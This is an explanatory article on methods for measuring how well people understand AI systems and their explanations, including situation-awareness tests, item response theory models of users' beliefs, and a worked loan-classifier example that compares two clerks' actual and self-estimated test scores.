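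In a related exercise called ShadowBox Lite, users list what is right and wrong with a proposed explanation and then compare their list with an expert's. The comparison can teach them something, so it should come at the end of a study.

The results of these methods don't always match performance. *Measures for explainable AI* cites one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method. It also suggests that researchers could examine the mental models of 10 to 12 people and, if these match their performance, measure only performance in later studies. That would save a lot of work, but with so few people, researchers could easily miss a moderate relationship between the two.

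Interviews can probe a user's understanding more deeply than a written explanation can. *Applying Interdisciplinary Frameworks to Understand Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports a study in which 30 people received an explanation of an algorithm used in public employment services. The researchers coded their answers with a framework from education, which holds that people who understand something can explain it, interpret it, apply it, empathise, take another perspective and reflect on what they know. The coding showed when people combined several of these abilities in one answer, and when they had forgotten the explanation or couldn't apply it. A related interview study, *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), argues that watching people form their answers helps distinguish understanding from recall. A clerk who repeats a sentence from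 the screen may only remember it, so an interviewer can ask her what it means for a different applicant.

Teach-back, diagrams and planted errors all require a correct description of the system to mark the answers against, and for a large neural network nobody may have one. For a prediction test, the researcher only has to run the system and record its output. The bank could partly avoid this problem by limiting its list to facts it can check by running the classifier, such as how often the decision changes when an applicant has one more missed payment.

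### Pausing the task to ask questions

Some XAI researchers have borrowed a framework from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, applied the idea to explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, summarise the three levels:

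- **Perception** is knowing what the AI did or is doing. The clerk might have to say whether the classifier approved the last applicant.
- **Comprehension** is knowing why it did so and what this means for its goals. She might have to name the factor that led it to decline her.
- **Projection** is knowing what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would change the outcome. She might have to say whether it would have approved the applicant with one missed payment instead of two.

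Forward and counterfactual simulation both belong to the third level. Researchers using the framework first analyse a person's goals and the information each goal requires, so the questions differ between users. A declined applicant mainly needs to know what would change her result, while an auditor may need to know why the classifier treats two groups differently.

The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers stop the task at a random moment, blank the display and ask factual questions. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) reports an experiment that used SAGAT to study how different XAI techniques affect awareness at each level. It also warns that the test is highly intrusive, because people have to interrupt what they are doing.

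Blanking the display stops people from looking up the answers, but it also makes some of the questions a test of memory. Testing memory is reasonable for someone supervising moving robots, who may have no time to look twice, but it matters less for a loan clerk who can find a figure again in two seconds.

Researchers can avoid the interruption by asking people to rate their own awareness afterwards. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes the most popular questionnaire for this, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which combines ten ratings:

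Awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Suppose a clerk's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply. Her SART score is 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. If a tidier screen makes the work feel less complex and her demand rating falls to 9, her score rises to 24, although her rating of her own understanding hasn't changed. Like an explanation-satisfaction score, a SART score can therefore rise because a task is more comfortable, without anyone learning more.

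### Understanding as several abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues extended this approach in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence* (2024), drawing on psychology and philosophy as well as human factors. They describe understanding by what it enables a person to do. Their model, as Stumpf and colleagues summarise it, has six levels of skill that researchers can test and that should correspond to different degrees of understanding.

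The model is meant to make studies easier to compare. Two papers may both report that explanations "improved understanding" even though one tested whether people could read a chart and the other whether they could predict the system's decisions. A third paper that finds no improvement may contradict neither of them. Naming the ability each study tested would make this obvious.

Buschmeier and colleagues describe a short computer program that prints the lyrics of a song counting down from 99 bottles. Someone with shallow practical knowledge can make it start at 77 instead. The program also prints "1 bottles" near the end, which is much harder to fix because it requires rearranging the program's lines and combining several loops. A test that included only the first task would give a beginner and an experienced programmer the same score.

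Researchers shouldn't assume that people who manage a harder task can also manage the easier ones, although the word "levels" suggests this and it may often be true. In the experiment with jagged curves and heatmaps, some people could predict the AI's decisions but not state its rule, while others could state the rule but not predict the decisions. A study therefore has to test both abilities to make claims about both.

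The drawback of this approach is that it gives no single measure of how well someone understands a system. Researchers can choose which abilities to test, and could favour the ones their explanations happen to improve. Their results would be more convincing if they chose the abilities in advance, based on what users need to do.

### Modelling what people think an AI can do

The tests so far have questions with right answers, but researchers can also study people's beliefs about where an AI succeeds and estimate what those beliefs have in common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) does this with item response theory, which education researchers use to estimate each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty. Participants estimated how well they had done on sets of problems, and how well another person or an AI agent would do. From these answers, the model estimates how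 able each participant thinks the agent is and how difficult they think each set is for it.

In the simplest version of item response theory:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

Suppose a clerk expects the loan classifier to be right about 90% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones. The log-odds are 2.2 and 0. If we set the average difficulty to zero, the ability she attributes to the classifier is their average, 1.1. She attributes a difficulty of −1.1 to the salaried group and 1.1 to the self-employed group. Another clerk expects the classifier to be right about 75% of both groups. He attributes the same ability to it but a difficulty of 0 to each group.

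| | Ability | Difficulty, salaried | Difficulty, self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk's belief | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Second clerk's belief | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual performance (90% and 40% right) | 0.9 | −1.3 | 1.3 |

Both clerks overestimate the classifier by the same small amount, but only the first knows where it has trouble. This method is more informative than a single rating of trust or expected accuracy because it shows researchers what kind of mistake someone is making. However, it needs estimates for many kinds of case, and it measures only how well people think the AI will do. A clerk could give exactly the right estimates without knowing why the classifier has trouble with self-employed applicants.

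Nobody can estimate a general-purpose language model's accuracy on every kind of question, so people have to generalise from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's beliefs about whether it will get another one right. For example, someone might see a model solve a difficult physics problem and then judge how likely it is to get a simple sum right.

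The researchers collected about 19,000 examples of such judgments across 79 tasks. They found that language-processing methods could predict how people generalise, so these judgments follow consistent patterns. They also found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse on the questions people choose to use them for, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

This can happen if a more capable model makes people too ambitious. Suppose an old model is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. People see it fail on hard questions and give it only 100 easy ones, so it makes 5 mistakes. A new model is right on 90% of both kinds. People see it succeed on hard questions, assume it is almost perfect on easy ones, and give it 100 of each, so it makes 20 mistakes. If each right answer is worth £1 and each mistake costs £10, the old model earns £45 and the new one loses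 £20, even though the new one is more accurate overall.

The users in this example reasoned sensibly, since a person who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones. But an AI that solves hard problems may still fail on easy ones. Unexpected failures, as well as bad explanations, can therefore give users a poor mental model. The bank might help its clerks more by making the classifier's mistakes easier to predict than by explaining them better.

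The human generalization function describes how people in general draw conclusions, which limits its use as a measure of understanding. To find out whether a particular clerk has an accurate picture of the classifier, the bank would still have to compare what she expects of it with how it performs.

### Measuring perceived and actual understanding together

Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar recommended that researchers measure both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023) had already proposed a similar combination of comprehension, confidence and contentment. Stumpf and colleagues put more emphasis on comparing perceived with actual understanding. People who overestimate their understanding may use the system too much, and those who underestimate it may use the system too little.

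In the proposal, people rate their perceived understanding by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave". They also answer objective questions, which researchers can design using the situation-awareness framework. The report recommends testing people before and after they receive explanations, asking how confident they are about each item, and analysing individual questions as well as total scores.

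This proposal is sensible, but a rating of 5 out of 7 and a test score of 60% are on different scales, so the bank can't subtract one from the other. It could solve this by asking clerks how many questions they think they got right in each part of the test.

Agreement between expected and actual scores also doesn't show that a user understands the system. A clerk who expects to get 3 out of 10 and does so is realistic about how little she knows, just as a user can have an ECE of 0 while guessing. Evaluators should look at the actual score first, then compare it with the expected score to see whether the clerk is likely to notice her own mistakes.

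For the loan classifier, a full set of tests could have four parts:

- **Reading the explanation (10 questions).** Which factor counted most against this applicant? The chart contains the answer.
- **Limits of the explanation (10 questions).** Is debt the most important factor for all applicants? The clerk should say that she can't tell from a chart about one person.
- **Planted errors (10 statements).** Is it true that the classifier is equally accurate for salaried and self-employed applicants? The bank's records show that it isn't.
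- **Prediction (20 new applications).** Will the classifier approve or decline this applicant? The explanations are hidden, and the classifier is wrong about half of the cases.

User G learned about the classifier from a training course. User H skipped the course but has worked with the classifier for two years. They estimate their scores after each part, before seeing any results.

| Part | G's score | G's estimate | H's score | H's estimate |
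|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | 9 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Limits of the explanation | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Planted errors | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction | 10 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Total out of 50 | 29 | 42 | 29 | 29 |

Both clerks score 29 out of 50, but they know very different things. User G can read the chart and recognise the planted false statements about the classifier, but she predicts its decisions no better than chance. User H reads the chart badly and recognises the false statements no better than chance, yet he correctly predicts 16 of the 20 decisions, and someone guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time.

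User H overestimates how well he reads explanations and underestimates how well he predicts decisions. These errors cancel, so his total estimate is exactly right and makes him look realistic about his own understanding. User G's estimates are accurate for the two parts she does well on and far too high for the other two. If the bank had asked her only about reading the chart, it would have concluded that she understood the classifier and knew how well she understood it.

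Based on these results, the bank could have User H help decide which applications need a second look, but he shouldn't explain refusals to applicants until he has learned to read the chart. User G could tell applicants which factors counted against them, but she would need to learn not to answer questions that the chart can't settle. She also needs practice with the classifier's actual decisions before anyone relies on her to catch its mistakes.
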